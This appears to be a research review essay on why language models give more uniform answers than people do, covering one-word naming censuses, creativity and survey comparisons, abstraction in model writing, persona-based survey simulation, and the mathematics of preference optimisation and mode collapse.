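When models don't give the most common answer, they tend to give the same alternative. "Mustard" made up 91% of the condiment answers other than "ketchup", and "broccoli" made up 83% of the vegetable answers other than "carrot". Asking for something unusual has a similar result. In an earlier round with 44 models, "Name a fruit" produced four different fruits and "Name an unusual fruit" produced 12, but durian and rambutan together made up 78% of the answers to the second question.

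Models do not seem to be simply repeating the words they saw most often in training. Parikh compared their answers with a database of word frequencies and found that the leading answer had the highest word frequency of the answers given in only 14 of the 96 categories. "Potato" is a more common word than "carrot", but only four of 828 answers for vegetables were "potato". "Serendipity" ranked 113th in frequency among the 122 words that models picked. If models had drawn from the same answers in proportion to word frequency, the leading answer's share would have averaged 12% instead of 63%.

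Within a category, more common words tended to be given as answers more often, with an average rank correlation of 0.30. But word frequency doesn't determine which answer is given most often or how large its lead is. Tests on open models suggest that most of the concentration appears during post-training, particularly supervised fine-tuning.

### Creativity tests

One-word answers are easy to count, but they are unlike most of what people ask of an assistant. *We're Different, We're the Same* (Wenger and Kenett, 2025) compared 102 people with seven now-outdated models from different developers, including GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5, on three creativity tests that allow somewhat longer answers. Wenger and Kenett converted each respondent's answers into an embedding and measured the distance between the embeddings of every two respondents in the same group. A distance near 0 means the answers are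 very similar.

| Test | Task | Average distance between models | Average distance between people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alternative uses | List creative uses for an object, such as a fork | 0.459 | 0.738 |
| Forward flow | Start from a word, such as "candle", and keep writing the next word that comes to mind | 0.534 | 0.835 |
| Divergent association | List ten words that are as unrelated as possible | 0.665 | 0.819 |

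Individually, the models were about as original as the people, scoring slightly higher on two of the tests and slightly lower on forward flow. A user who sees only one model's answers could therefore find them quite creative and be unable to tell that other models would suggest much the same.

Similar phrasing can make texts look alike even when their ideas differ. Wenger and Kenett checked for this by keeping only the one-word answers to the alternative uses test. The average distances rose to 0.708 for models and 0.850 for people. The gap was about half as large as before, so phrasing probably contributed to it, but a clear difference in content remained.

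### The dispute over embedding similarity

*Artificial Hivemind* extended the comparison to requests that people had typed into a chatbot. It collected 50 responses from every model to each of 100 open-ended requests. In 79% of cases, the average similarity between one model's responses to the same request was above 0.8, where 1 means identical. Responses from different models also overlapped, and the 50 most similar responses to a request came from about eight of 25 models on average. In the best-known example, responses to a request for a metaphor about time formed two clusters, "time is a river" and "time is a weaver".

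The study also had 25 people rate each of 750 responses. Scores from reward models and other automated judges matched the average human ratings less well among responses that people considered about equally good. If developers train a model on such scores, it may learn to prefer one of several answers that people like equally. But the study didn't have people answer the requests themselves, so it can't show that their answers would have been more varied.

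Its baseline was the similarity between responses to different requests, only about 0.11. Schaeffer and colleagues object that almost any two sensible responses to the same request would be more similar than this, since they share a topic and much of their vocabulary. They took responses from 43 of the original models and looked at pairs that answered the same request with different ideas, such as time as a river and time as a thief. To identify different ideas, they had a language model label each response and, separately, clustered the embeddings.

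| Pairs of responses | Share with similarity above 0.8 |
|---|---|
| Different requests | 0.05% |
| Same request, different ideas according to a language model | 20% |
| Same request, different ideas according to clustering | 32% |
| Same request, all pairs in the original study | 61% |

The last figure comes from a sampling method meant to increase variety, and the original study's ordinary settings gave at least as high a share. A similarity above 0.8 is therefore weak evidence that two responses express the same idea. Still, pairs in the original study passed this threshold 1.9 to 3.1 times as often as pairs with different ideas, so some convergence remains despite the objection.

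The time metaphors provide evidence that doesn't depend on embeddings. Schaeffer and colleagues had a language model read each response and record what it compared time to. Of the responses from the original 43 models, 90% compared time to a river and only 3% to weaving. The description of two clusters was therefore wrong, but the responses were still highly concentrated on one idea. Of new responses from 15 more recent models, 80.5% used a river. But time was among the least varied of the 12 topics they tried, so these figures overstate how uniform metaphors usually are.

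People may also compare time to a river, a metaphor that goes back at least to Heraclitus. Schaeffer and colleagues collected human responses to three prompts to find out, but they suspected that language models had written most of the responses and did not use them as a baseline.

The objection is weaker against Wenger and Kenett, because their human participants answered the same prompts as the models and both sets of answers were processed with the same embedding model. It doesn't apply to the census. The evidence that different models converge is therefore much stronger than the disputed similarity scores alone.

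### Older and newer models

If developers train on similar data and copy each other's methods, each generation of models might be more alike than the last. The census results are mixed. These are surprisal scores for selected models from six developers, in order of release.

| Family | Scores |
|---|---|
| GPT | GPT-3.5 Turbo 2.06, GPT-6.1 Sol 1.24 |
| Gemini | 2.5 Pro 2.11, 3.8 Flash 1.20 |
| Grok | 4.20 1.82, 4.7 1.20 |
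| Qwen | 2.5 72B 1.98, 3.8 2.4T 1.20 |
| DeepSeek | V3-0324 1.61, V3.2 3.23, V4 Pro 1.81 |
| Claude | 3 Haiku 2.29, Opus 4.5 1.00, Sonnet 5.5 1.98 |

GPT, Gemini, Grok and Qwen became more conventional, and DeepSeek moved in both directions. Claude models became more conventional up to Opus 4.5, but several later ones moved away from the consensus. Fable 5 scored 1.76 and Opus 5 scored 1.67, while Sonnet 5, Fable 5.1 and Opus 5.5 remained between 1.19 and 1.35.

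Some of the apparent decline comes from comparing large models with small ones, as in the Gemini row. Within the six families, the correlation between release order and score was −0.27. When Parikh compared small models only with small models and flagships only with flagships, it shrank to −0.12, which could easily be chance. Parikh also tested the models as companies serve them, often with reasoning switched on, which made most models' answers more conventional.

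*Are LLMs becoming similarly creative?* (Patel, Crossman and colleagues, 2026) found a more consistent trend toward similarity between models from different developers. The study tested 68 models released between March 2023 and July 2026 on the alternative uses test and the 100 requests from *Artificial Hivemind*. It grouped the models into nine successive release periods and measured the embedding distance between different developers' models within each period. The average distance fell from about 0.50 to below 0.40 on the alternative uses test, but only from about 0.34 to just above 0.32 on the 100 requests. Both distances fell in all 1,000 reruns with different models representing each developer.

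The large drop comes from a single task with ten objects. Patel and colleagues treated each list of uses as one text and did not control for its length, so newer models might look more alike partly because they write longer lists or format them similarly. Together, the two studies suggest growing similarity in some model families and on some tasks, but they don't establish a general trend.

### From naming things to holding opinions

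The census shows that model answers concentrate even when a question has no correct answer and no controversial ones, so accuracy and political caution can't be the only reasons models give uniform answers. Open-ended questions also show a loss of variety that a yes/no question would miss, since two options can never yield more than two effective answers.

But psychologists use naming tasks to study how people organise concepts in memory, not what they prefer. As Banks and Connell explain, people tend to name typical examples more often and earlier, so someone who says "apple" first may like mangoes much better. The same may be true of a model, so its answers to "Name a fruit" are poor evidence of which fruit it would recommend.

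On the "country" question, most students named the country they lived in. People also draw on their circumstances when a survey asks about their job, bank or neighbours. A model without a persona has no such circumstances, so its answers could be more varied than people's when most people share the same background, and less varied when their backgrounds differ.

One-word questions also don't measure hesitation, since a student who wavered between "oak" and "maple" before answering "oak" produces the same data as one who thought only of oaks.

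A model's place in the ranking also does not show how conventional its opinions are. Even for the same categories, the ranking based on one-word replies correlated at only 0.58 with a ranking based on replies of any length. Giving an opinion on a moral question is even less like naming a tree in one word. The agreement between different models' advice on divisive dilemmas is more direct evidence about their moral opinions.

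## Answers in free text: similarity and abstraction

Free-text answers let researchers compare the reasons for an opinion as well as the opinion itself. Critics say that models speak in generalities in these answers. Similarity and abstraction need separate evidence, because answers can all tell the same specific anecdote, or differ from one another while all being general.

### Human answers that a model may have written

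These comparisons need text that people wrote themselves, and researchers can no longer assume they have it. In *Generative AI Meets Open-Ended Survey Responses*, Zhang, Xu and Alvero (2025) surveyed users of Prolific, a website that recruits paid research participants, and 34% said they had used a language model to help answer open-ended survey questions. *AI-Generated Survey Responses Could Make Research Less Accurate* (Zulkey, 2024) reports that fewer than 10% did so very often, and that the most common reason was needing help to express their thoughts.

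Suspected AI use varies widely between recruitment sites. Xu and Malkin (2026), in *A Penny for Your Prompts*, ran a survey about drones and privacy in the summer of 2025 and recorded when participants copied and pasted text. They suspected a participant of using AI if that person copied a survey question and pasted in outside text, pasted an answer to every open question, or admitted to using AI. They suspected 8% of participants on Prolific and 83.7% on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an older site for paid online tasks. When the survey asked Prolific participants not to use AI, they found no suspected use. Blocking copy and paste on Mechanical Turk seemed to reduce AI use, but 29.4% of participants there gave useless answers, such as "yes" to an open question.

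If some of the "human" answers come from models, people and models will look more alike than they are. Zhang and colleagues avoided this by taking human answers from three studies that predate ChatGPT. They found that the models' answers were more similar to one another and more positive than the human answers, particularly when describing social groups. The human answers contained more dehumanising descriptions of Black Americans, Democrats and Republicans. So some of the variety that models lack is hostility, which researchers need if they want to measure prejudice, though most users of an assistant won't miss it.

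### More themes and less variety

Xu and Malkin also compared the answers of the 46 suspected AI users with those of the other 153 participants in the conditions that allowed pasting. One open-ended question was about how drone operators should handle people's data.

| | Suspected AI users | Other participants |
|---|---|---|
| Median length | 31 words | 12 words |
| Median number of themes | 4 | 1 |
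| Average embedding similarity within the group | 0.535 | 0.347 |
| Average Jaccard similarity within the group | 0.125 | 0.099 |

The suspected AI answers thus covered more themes but resembled one another more. Naming more themes per answer can by itself make answers more similar. Jaccard similarity is the number of items that two answers share, divided by the number that appear in either. Suppose there are six possible themes, such as deletion, consent and encryption. If each person names one at random, two people name the same theme a sixth of the time, so their average similarity is 0.17. If each model answer names four at random, any two answers must share at least two themes, and their average similarity is 0.52.

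In this invented case, both groups mention all six themes equally often, so the models' range of ideas is as wide as the people's. The models' answers are more alike only because each one mentions most of the themes. Greater similarity between long answers is therefore weak evidence that a model has fewer ideas. Counting how often each theme appears in the whole group would be a better test. Theme frequencies did differ in the drone survey, where participants who were not suspected of using AI asked for their data to be deleted nearly three times as often as suspected AI users did.

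A bigger weakness is that the comparison is mostly between participants from two websites. The published rates imply that 41 of the 46 suspected AI users came from Mechanical Turk, while 145 of the other 153 participants came from Prolific. About 41% of the Mechanical Turk participants also had closely related internet addresses, so some of them may have been working together. Some of the similarity could come from a few people filling in the survey several times. The human answers that Zhang and colleagues used don't have this problem, so their result is better evidence that model answers are more alike than human answers.

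### Similar style or similar content

Abdulhai, White and colleagues (2026) found a similar loss of variety in opinion essays. For *How LLMs Distort Our Written Language*, they asked 100 Americans to write about whether money leads to happiness, and randomly gave 55 of them access to GPT-4o-mini. About half of the 55 used it heavily. The embeddings of the heavy users' essays formed a tight cluster, while those of essays by people without access were widely scattered. Essays by people who only consulted the model looked much like those of people who didn't have it.

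Heavy use of the model was also associated with a 69% rise in the share of essays that took a neutral position, whereas models are decisive on many forced choices. However, participants chose how much to use the model, and those who had it write for them may have cared less about the question.

Researchers disagree about whether models change what a text means or only how it sounds. Zhivar Sourati and colleagues analyzed more than 880,000 texts and found that language models make writing styles more similar without changing the overall meaning, according to Nature Asia's *Artificial intelligence* (2026). Abdulhai and colleagues found that models changed the meaning too. They had three models revise 86 student essays about self-driving cars, written in 2021, and compared the results with the students' own revisions. On a map of the essays' embeddings, the students' revisions moved the essays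 short distances in different directions, while the models' revisions moved them further and all in much the same direction. Even when told only to correct the grammar, a model sometimes changed an essay's conclusion.

Both findings could be right, since an essay can keep its topic and most of its points while its verdict becomes milder. France and Albinsson (2026), in *Synthetic Consumer Insight Generation with Large Language Models*, compared answers from 173 American students and six models on impressions of five cities, including Las Vegas and New Orleans. The students' and models' answers covered many of the same broad topics but differed in style and linguistic structure.

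### The values behind a verdict

The reasons people give for moral judgements offer a more specific test of content. For *The Pluralistic Moral Gap*, Russo, Röttger and colleagues (2025) collected 1,618 personal dilemmas from a Reddit forum where users ask whether they behaved badly. The dilemmas had an average of 32 comments each, and every comment gave a verdict and a reason. Ten models, all now outdated, judged each dilemma as many times as people had.

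To compare the reasons, Russo and colleagues used a language model that extracts moral values from text. It found 3,783 different expressions, many of them nearly identical, such as "emotional well-being of Michael" and "emotional well-being of your brother". The researchers grouped these by embedding similarity, and five annotators then corrected the groups by hand, which left 60 values.

| Value | Share of models' mentions | Share of people's mentions |
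|---|---|---|
| Autonomy | 22.3% | 5.5% |
| Care | 12.7% | 3.9% |
| Well-being | 10.9% | 2.2% |
| Respect | 7.8% | 4.2% |
| Compassion | 6.6% | 4.5% |
| Each group's ten most common values | 81.6% | 35.2% |

Nine of the ten most common values were the same for people and models. The models mainly lacked the less common ones.

The average normalised entropy of the values named in each dilemma was 0.57 for people and 0.46 for models. If a score of 1 means an even spread over all 60 values, these scores are equivalent to an even spread over about ten values per dilemma for people and between six and seven for models. This gap is much smaller than expected from the top-ten shares, likely because models name the same values in dilemma after dilemma, while the values people name depend more on the situation.

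Part of this may come from how the dilemmas were presented. The Reddit users read the original posts, while the models read an abstracted retelling that Russo and colleagues had GPT-4o-mini write so that the models wouldn't recognise the forum. A retelling that leaves out details also removes reasons to mention less common values. The result still fits the other evidence of homogenisation, but a fairer test would give both groups the same text.

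It also can't show whether the models' reasons were more abstract, because the method replaces every reason with the name of a value. For example, "you promised Michael you'd be there" and "trust is the foundation of friendship" could both become "honesty".

### What an abstract answer looks like

In an invented example, a person and a model are asked whether the town library should open on Sundays. The person writes, "Yes. My dad did his job applications there after our internet got cut off in March." The model writes, "Yes. Weekend access supports lifelong learning and the inclusion of disadvantaged residents." The answers are similar in length and may reflect the same concern, but only the person mentions a specific event.

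Two more invented answers show why this contrast is hard to measure.

| Answer | Concrete words | First person | Particular person or event |
|---|---|---|---|
| "My dad did his job applications there…" | Some | Yes | Yes |
| "Weekend access supports lifelong learning…" | Few | No | No |
| "Libraries have books, desks and computers." | Many | No | No |
| "I care about fairness and education." | Few | Yes | No |

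Only the first answer is concrete in the sense relevant here. A program that scores the concreteness of words would rate the third highest, and one that counts first-person pronouns would give the first and fourth similar scores. Most available studies measure something in the first two columns of scores, or a grammatical feature that often goes with them.

### What readers notice

Some of the complaints that model answers are too general come from qualitative researchers. For *'Simulacrum of Stories'* (Kapania, Agnew and colleagues, 2024), 19 of these researchers each repeated an interview from one of their own studies with a language model as the participant. At first, they were surprised that the model's stories resembled those of their real participants. After several exchanges, they noticed that the answers lacked contextual depth and what Kapania and colleagues call palpability.

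The prompt doesn't easily explain this, because the template the researchers started from told the model to share lived experiences and anecdotes and to give detailed, "non-generic" responses. But the researchers knew they were talking to a model, many were sceptical from the start, and nobody counted how many events the human and simulated participants mentioned. The study is therefore good evidence that experienced interviewers find something missing, but much weaker evidence of how large the difference is.

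More recent interviews suggest that completeness is part of the problem. In *Inspectable LLM-Simulated Participants for Qualitative Interview Rehearsal* (2026), 21 people practised interviewing simulated participants and often found the answers plausible but unsurprising. One said the responses "covered everything" she wanted to hear, whereas real interviewees reveal things "bit by bit". Model answers in the drone survey were similarly broad, with four themes each compared with one in human answers. An answer that covers every consideration may seem impersonal even if it is as detailed as a human one, because people usually dwell on the one thing that matters to them.

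Zhang and colleagues provide the most direct comparison for survey opinions. People in the studies from before ChatGPT tended to use more concrete and emotionally charged language than the models, whose language was more neutral and abstract. But the questions were about race, politics and other sensitive subjects, where developers train assistants to be careful. Avoiding insults could account for some of the difference, since an insult such as "rats" is a very concrete word but doesn't describe anything that happened. It is unclear whether models' answers would be equally abstract on less sensitive subjects such as libraries or barking dogs.

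### Nouns, pronouns and dates

In *Do LLMs write like humans?*, Reinhart, Markey and colleagues (2024) measured a related difference more precisely. They collected thousands of English texts, including news, fiction, blogs and speech. They gave each of six models about the first 500 words of a text, asked for 500 more in the same style, and compared the model's continuation with what the human author had written next.

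GPT-4o used nominalisations 2.1 times as often as people did. These are nouns made from verbs or adjectives, such as "development" from "develop", or "inclusion" in the invented library answers. They let a writer mention an action without saying who did it or when. The two post-trained Llama models also used them more often than people did, while their base versions stayed close to the human rate.

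This is strong evidence of a noun-heavy style, but a noun-heavy style is not necessarily abstract. The largest difference was in present participial clauses, which GPT-4o used 5.3 times as often as people. One example, "Bryan, leaning on his agility, dances around the ring", describes a particular wrestler in a particular match. GPT-4o also used the word "tapestry" in 23% of its texts, and that word would be rated as concrete even when used as a metaphor.

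Results for scientific writing are also mixed. According to *What Are LLMs Doing to Scientific Communication?* (2026), models often remove dates when asked to improve a text, which makes it less specific. But the texts they modify also contain more words associated with the senses and movement, such as "highlight". A study could therefore find that models make writing more abstract or less abstract, depending on whether it counts dates or sensory words.

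The essays that Abdulhai and colleagues collected are closer to ordinary opinions. Compared with essays by people without access to the model, those by heavy users contained about half as many pronouns, 14% more nouns and 33% more adjectives. They also relied less on personal experience and more on statistics and expert opinion.

The essays about self-driving cars allow a cleaner comparison, because the students and the models revised the same drafts with the same expert feedback. The students typically changed the share of each word class by less than 5%. All three models cut pronouns by 40% to 60%, and by at least 31% when told to make minimal edits. One student had compared self-driving cars to something from *Back to the Future*, and Gemini 2.5 Flash replaced this with "futuristic fiction".

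So models make people's opinion essays less personal, even when the author has already supplied the personal material. This is probably the best quantitative support for the claim about abstraction, but it is indirect. Pronouns include words like "it" and "they", and editing an essay is a different task from answering a question.

### Associations with single words

The most direct test with concreteness ratings found almost no difference between people and models. In *Modeling the Human Lexicon under Temperature Variations*, Rodriguez, Candito and Huyghe (2026) gave three models each of 490 words 100 times and recorded the first word the model came up with. They compared these responses with those of about 100 people per word. To account for differences between the prompt words, they divided the concreteness of each response by that of its prompt, both rated from 1 to 5. A ratio above 1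 means the response was more concrete than the prompt.

The average ratio was 1.14 for people and 1.12, 1.18 and 1.05 for the models. Whether a response came from people or from a particular model explained only 0.3% of the variation. When the prompt was abstract, people moved to slightly more concrete words than the models did, as critics would expect. When the prompt was concrete, the models' responses were relatively more concrete.

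These averages count each different response once, however common it was. For example, 47% of people responded "sand" to "beach", but "sand" had no more weight in the human average than a word only one person gave. The result therefore describes the range of responses better than the typical response. The models were fairly small, with 7 to 32 billion parameters. The study's findings on variety match those of the one-word census. People gave 30 different responses to "beach", while the largest model responded "sand" all 100 times.

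Chlapanis, Menis Mastromichalakis and Papadimitriou (2026), in *The Grounding Gap*, tested how 21 newer models describe abstract concepts, such as justice. Their first experiment repeated a German study in which people listed four properties, situations or associations for each abstract noun. A language model sorted the models' answers into the original study's four categories. For "sympathy", the example in the instructions, "hug" counts as sensory, "friends" as social, "joy" as an inner state and "sun" as a verbal association.

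| Who answers | Sensory or social | Inner states and emotions | Verbal associations |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 41.5% | 32.5% | 26.0% |
| GPT-5.4 | 41.6% | 13.5% | 44.7% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 38.2% | 13.5% | 48.1% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 44.3% | 7.6% | 47.9% |

The models mentioned feelings and other inner states less than half as often as people did, and gave more verbal associations instead. They did not generally avoid things that people can see, hear or touch.

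The models' answers most clearly lack emotion, which agrees with what Zhang and colleagues found in survey answers. The pattern is not simply a lean towards abstraction. The category of verbal associations combines abstract descriptions with thematic links, and a link such as "sun" can be a very concrete word. "Joy" belongs to the category that models neglect, but it would have a fairly low concreteness rating because nobody can see or touch joy.

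The study's main result is that no model's answers had a correlation above 0.38 with people's, compared with about 0.97 between two groups of people. For each of the four categories, Chlapanis and colleagues correlated the human and model shares across all 293 nouns, then averaged the four results. This average doesn't show which categories models use more than people do. If people described "celebration" with sights and sounds and "guilt" with feelings, and a model did the reverse, their totals in every category could be identical even though they disagreed about each word.

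A second experiment, based on a study in English, gave nearly the same result, with a best correlation of 0.37 against 0.92 for people, so translating the German nouns into English probably doesn't explain the low correlation. When asked to rate how strongly words relate to emotion, colour, sound and so on, the best model reached a correlation of 0.76 with people, against a human ceiling of about 0.87. The models can apparently identify a word's emotional meaning but don't mention it unprompted.

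### Length, register and prompting

Most of the evidence on abstraction is quantitative, but only the survey answers that Zhang and colleagues studied and the essays that Abdulhai and colleagues studied are about opinions. Testing the claim about abstraction requires counting the specific people and events in human and model answers of equal length to the same opinion question. None of the studies above did this.

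Length can't explain the results for single words or the noun-heavy style that Reinhart and colleagues found in passages of about 500 words, but it may well affect survey answers. In *LLMs Don't Respond Like Humans*, Huang, Sepulvado and Lerner (2025) asked about 1,000 Americans and five models what AI means to them, and no model's answers matched the human answers in length. One model gave a long definition that ended with AI's potential to "revolutionize various industries". After the researchers trained GPT-3.5 on 100 of the human answers, its answers became much shorter, but many were still general, such as "AI is the future!" A question that asks for a definition also invites general answers from both people and models.

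Differences in register, the style that suits a situation, are a more plausible explanation, though probably not a complete one. People type a survey answer like a message, while an assistant tends to write a small essay. If register explained the whole difference, showing the model the right style should remove it. Reinhart and colleagues gave each model 500 words of the original author's writing, but the nominalisations remained. *ChatGPT-generated texts show authorship traits that identify them as non-human* (2025) also describes a dense, noun-heavy style, which prompting reduced only marginally.

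When Chlapanis and colleagues asked three frontier models for twelve properties instead of four, the share of verbal associations fell by 9 to 12 percentage points and sensory properties became more common. The models' lean towards verbal associations thus depends partly on how many properties they are asked for. They still mentioned inner states at about half the human rate or less.

They also told the models to recall specific moments when they had encountered the concept. If the models were merely being formal, this should have made their answers more human-like, but it lowered the correlation with people for all three models, for instance from 0.26 to 0.16 for Gemini 3.1 Pro. Telling the models to write the first things an ordinary person would think of raised the correlation to 0.34 for Claude Opus 4.6 and 0.30 for Gemini, but made almost no difference for GPT-5.4.

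## Mathematical accounts of why answers concentrate

Language models give less varied answers than people do in surveys, dilemmas and one-word questions, which suggests causes that don't depend on the task. Researchers have proposed three main causes: personas omit much of what makes people differ, preference optimisation turns small majorities into near-unanimity, and the people who rate answers favour familiar text. Each explanation rests on a short piece of mathematics that shows its assumptions and how much it could reduce variety.

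### Personas that leave out what matters

*Valid Survey Simulations with Limited Human Data* (2025) gives an example from an American nutrition survey. Two white women aged 67 can have identical recorded traits even though one consumes 800 kilocalories and the other 2,200. A model that gives its best guess for each profile predicts the same intake for both women.

The law of total variance shows how much variety this costs. If Y is a person's answer and X is their profile, then

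Var(Y) = average of Var(Y | X) + variance of the average of Y given X.

The first term on the right is the variation among people who share a profile, and the second is the variation between the averages of different profiles. A model that returns the true average for every profile keeps the second term and loses the first. If traits explain a share R² of the variance, the model's SD ratio is √R². When traits explain 24%, the ratio is √0.24 ≈ 0.49. This is about as low as the ratios in some survey replications, even though the model in this example gets every profile's average right.

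The limit applies only when a model gives its best guess for each profile. If it instead drew each answer at random from the true distribution of answers for that profile, its SD ratio would be 1, however little information the profile contained.

Researchers who judge models by accuracy encourage best guesses. Ziaei (2026), in *The Limits of Simulated Societies*, tested 16 models on six World Values Survey questions in 12 countries. The best model matched 57.9% of people's answers. A rule that gave everyone in a country that country's most common answer matched 63.2%, although its answers have no spread within a country. (The rule had an advantage, because Ziaei derived it from the same answers it had to match.)

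On a yes/no question, the best guess is the most common answer, because nobody can answer "60% yes". Guessing this way can exaggerate the differences between groups while leaving the SD ratio at 1, as in the earlier example of a model that says yes for every Democrat and no for every Republican. If the two groups are equally large, and 60% of Democrats and 40% of Republicans really say yes, party explains 4% of the variation in the real answers but all of it in the model's.

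Suchecki and Florès (2026) measured both effects in *Answering the persona, not the person*. They had two models answer 15 attitude questions as each of 14,000 European Social Survey respondents from 28 countries.

| | People | Gemini 2.5 Flash | GPT-5-mini |
|---|---|---|---|
| Variance explained by the persona, as a share of human variance | 19% | 62% | 47% |
| Correlation with the estimated average answer for the profile | 0.44 | 0.59 | 0.55 |
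| Correlation with the matched person's answer | | 0.28 | 0.26 |
| Number of independent patterns in the answers | 9.7 | 5.0 | 5.3 |

If the models had returned the true average for each profile, the persona would have explained 19% in their columns too, and their correlation with those averages would have been 1. Their answers were closer to the averages than people's answers were, as the missing-information account predicts. But they also exaggerated the differences between profiles, which that account predicts only if models pick the most common answer.

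The persona explained about 70% of the variance in Gemini's own answers and 73% in GPT-5-mini's. Together with the first row of the table, this implies SD ratios of roughly 0.94 and 0.80. These ratios look close to human only because exaggerated differences between profiles replaced much of the missing variation within them.

The models also relied on fewer facts. Personal values accounted for about a third of the predictable variation in people's answers, but more than half in Gemini's and about 70% in GPT-5-mini's. When Suchecki and Florès withheld the most influential fact, the second most influential took its place on 13 of the 15 questions.

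Other studies found similar exaggeration. Political views explain about 10% of the variation in Americans' attitudes to gender roles, but 60% to 69% of the variation in the answers of models tested in *When Synthetic Users Fail*. *Latent-Predisposition Personas for Heterogeneous and Reliable LLM Survey Simulation* (2026) found that party explained 2.5 to 7.6 times as much variance in three models' answers as in people's, and GPT-6.1 Sol was the most extreme. On one survey, the standard deviation of GPT-6.1 Sol's answers within each party was less than half that of people's answers. The researchers drew each answer from the model's distribution instead of asking for a best guess, so the distributions themselves must have been too narrow, which missing information can't explain.

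### How a small majority becomes near-unanimity

Preference optimisation offers an explanation for distributions that are too narrow. Let p₀(y) be the probability that the model gives answer y before this stage, r(y) the answer's reward, and π(y) its probability afterwards. Training looks for the π that maximises

Σ π(y) r(y) − (1/β) Σ π(y) ln[π(y) / p₀(y)].

The first sum is the average reward. The second is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which measures how much the model differs from the starting model. Developers subtract it as a penalty, partly to stop the model from producing nonsense that happens to score well. The starting model has usually already been through supervised fine-tuning.

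Dierking, Shapira and Boehmer (2026), in *What Is Lost in Post-Training?*, use this form of the objective and give its solution:

π*(y) = p₀(y) exp(β r(y)) / Σ p₀(z) exp(β r(z)),

where the sum runs over all possible answers z. Training thus multiplies each answer's original probability by a factor that grows exponentially with its reward, then rescales the results so that they add up to 1. Korbak, Perez and Buckley (2022), in *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference*, compare this to updating a belief, with the starting model as the prior. They also point out that without the penalty, maximising reward inevitably collapses the distribution.

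The rewards usually come from comparisons between pairs of answers. Under the Bradley–Terry model, the standard assumption, the share of raters who prefer answer A to answer B is

1 / (1 + exp(−[r(A) − r(B)])).

Suppose 55% of raters prefer the advice to talk to the neighbour with the barking dog, and 45% prefer the advice to complain to the council. The reward gap is ln(55/45) = 0.20. If the starting model is equally likely to give either piece of advice, the odds of "talk" after training are exp(0.20β). The first row of this table shows the resulting probabilities, and the other rows show the probabilities when the starting model favours one piece of advice.

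| Probability of "talk" before training | β = 1 | β = 10 | β = 20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 55% | 88% | 98% |
| 80% | 83% | 97% | 99.6% |
| 20% | 23% | 65% | 93% |
| 1% | 1.2% | 7% | 36% |

β sets how much reward counts relative to staying close to the starting model. At 0 nothing changes, and as β grows, the answer with the highest reward takes over completely. Its value means little on its own, because doubling every reward has the same effect as doubling β. Most papers use the letter for the inverse, so a value of 0.1 in those papers corresponds to β = 10.

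The trained model matches the raters' 55/45 split in only one cell of the table, where β is 1 and the starting model is evenly split. Another value of β could happen to match the split on a particular question, but no single value would do so across questions with different starting probabilities. Standard training isn't designed to produce this match.

Developers normally use much higher values of β. *Diverse Preference Learning for Capabilities and Alignment* (Slocum, Parker-Sartori and Hadfield-Menell, 2025) reports that typical settings correspond to a β between 10 and 100. If the model starts evenly split between two answers and raters favor one of them 80/20, a β of 10 raises the probability of that answer to 99.9999% in the trained model. DPO has the same optimum.

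These percentages apply only if training reaches the optimum. Real training often stops earlier, and a reward model only estimates what raters prefer. The raters' split also shows which reply they prefer from an assistant rather than what they would do themselves. A rater who would complain to the council may still prefer "talk to your neighbour" as an assistant's reply, so the majority that training amplifies may differ from the majority in a survey.

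### Disagreement about what to blame

Three analyses start from the same solution and draw attention to different parts of it.

Xiao, Li and colleagues (2024) emphasise the role of the starting model in *On the Algorithmic Bias of Aligning Large Language Models with RLHF*. They coined the term "preference collapse" for when a trained model virtually ignores a minority preference. In their analysis, this happens when the starting model is extremely lopsided, and it can happen even if the reward model represents the raters perfectly. In the last row of the table, the majority's preference nearly disappears at β = 1 because the starting model almost never answers "talk".

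Xiao and colleagues checked how lopsided starting models are by generating two responses to each prompt with Llama 2 7B and OPT-1.3B. One response was usually far more probable than the other, while the reward model's preferences were much more moderate. The researchers suspect that differences in length are part of the reason. A text's probability is the product of its tokens' probabilities, so ten extra tokens with a probability of 50% each make a text 1,024 times less likely.

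This shows that starting models assign uneven probabilities to exact texts, but not necessarily to opinions. The probability that a model recommends talking to the neighbour is the sum of the probabilities of every text that recommends it. That sum could be close to 50% even if the probabilities of any two of the texts differ a thousandfold. The result therefore applies more directly to one-letter survey answers than to written advice.

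Slocum and colleagues emphasise the penalty. The KL divergence combines two quantities, because

−KL = entropy of π + average of ln p₀(y) over the model's answers.

The penalty that keeps a model close to its starting point combines an entropy term, which rewards variety, with a term that rewards answers to which the starting model gives high probability. Standard training gives both terms the same weight, so a developer who wants more variety must also pull the model back towards its starting point and give up some of what it learned from raters. With the usual weak penalty, the model overweights majority views even when the starting model is evenly split between views.

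The KL penalty contains the only term that favours variety. *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) argues that the pressure to collapse comes from maximising average reward, and that the penalty only opposes it. An example from Xiao and colleagues supports this. If 51% of raters prefer one answer and training has no penalty, the best strategy is to give that answer every time, because any other answer lowers the average reward. This is compatible with blaming the penalty too, because reward creates the pressure, and the penalty is too weak, and too tied to the starting model, to preserve the raters' split.

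GX-Chen, Prakash and colleagues (2025) show in *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse* that, under common settings, the target defined by the reward, starting model and β has a single peak, so even a training run that works perfectly produces answers with little variety. If two answers start out equally likely, a reward gap of 0.1 makes the higher-reward answer more than 10⁴³ times as likely as the other at β = 1,000, a value they describe as commonly used.

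When two answers have the same reward, training leaves the ratio of their probabilities unchanged, whatever the value of β. An answer that starts out much rarer than an equally good one therefore remains so. Equal rewards are common in mathematics and programming tasks, where every correct solution typically earns a reward of 1.

A rare answer can overtake a common one if it has a higher reward. At β = 10, an answer that starts at 1% becomes as likely as one that starts at 99% if about 61% of raters prefer the rarer answer. GX-Chen and colleagues tested this rule in a small simulation with two good answers, one more likely at first and the other with a higher reward. The rule predicted that the more likely answer would change at β = 7.6, and it changed somewhere between 6.7 and 10.

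The equal-reward rule also qualifies a claim by Slocum and colleagues, who write that training would make a model use one of two synonyms nearly all the time even if raters hardly care which. Training doesn't change how often the model uses each synonym if raters split exactly 50/50, but if they split 51/49, the preferred synonym's share rises from 50% to 60% at β = 10 and to 98% at β = 100. The claim therefore holds only if raters lean slightly one way and β is near the top of its usual range.

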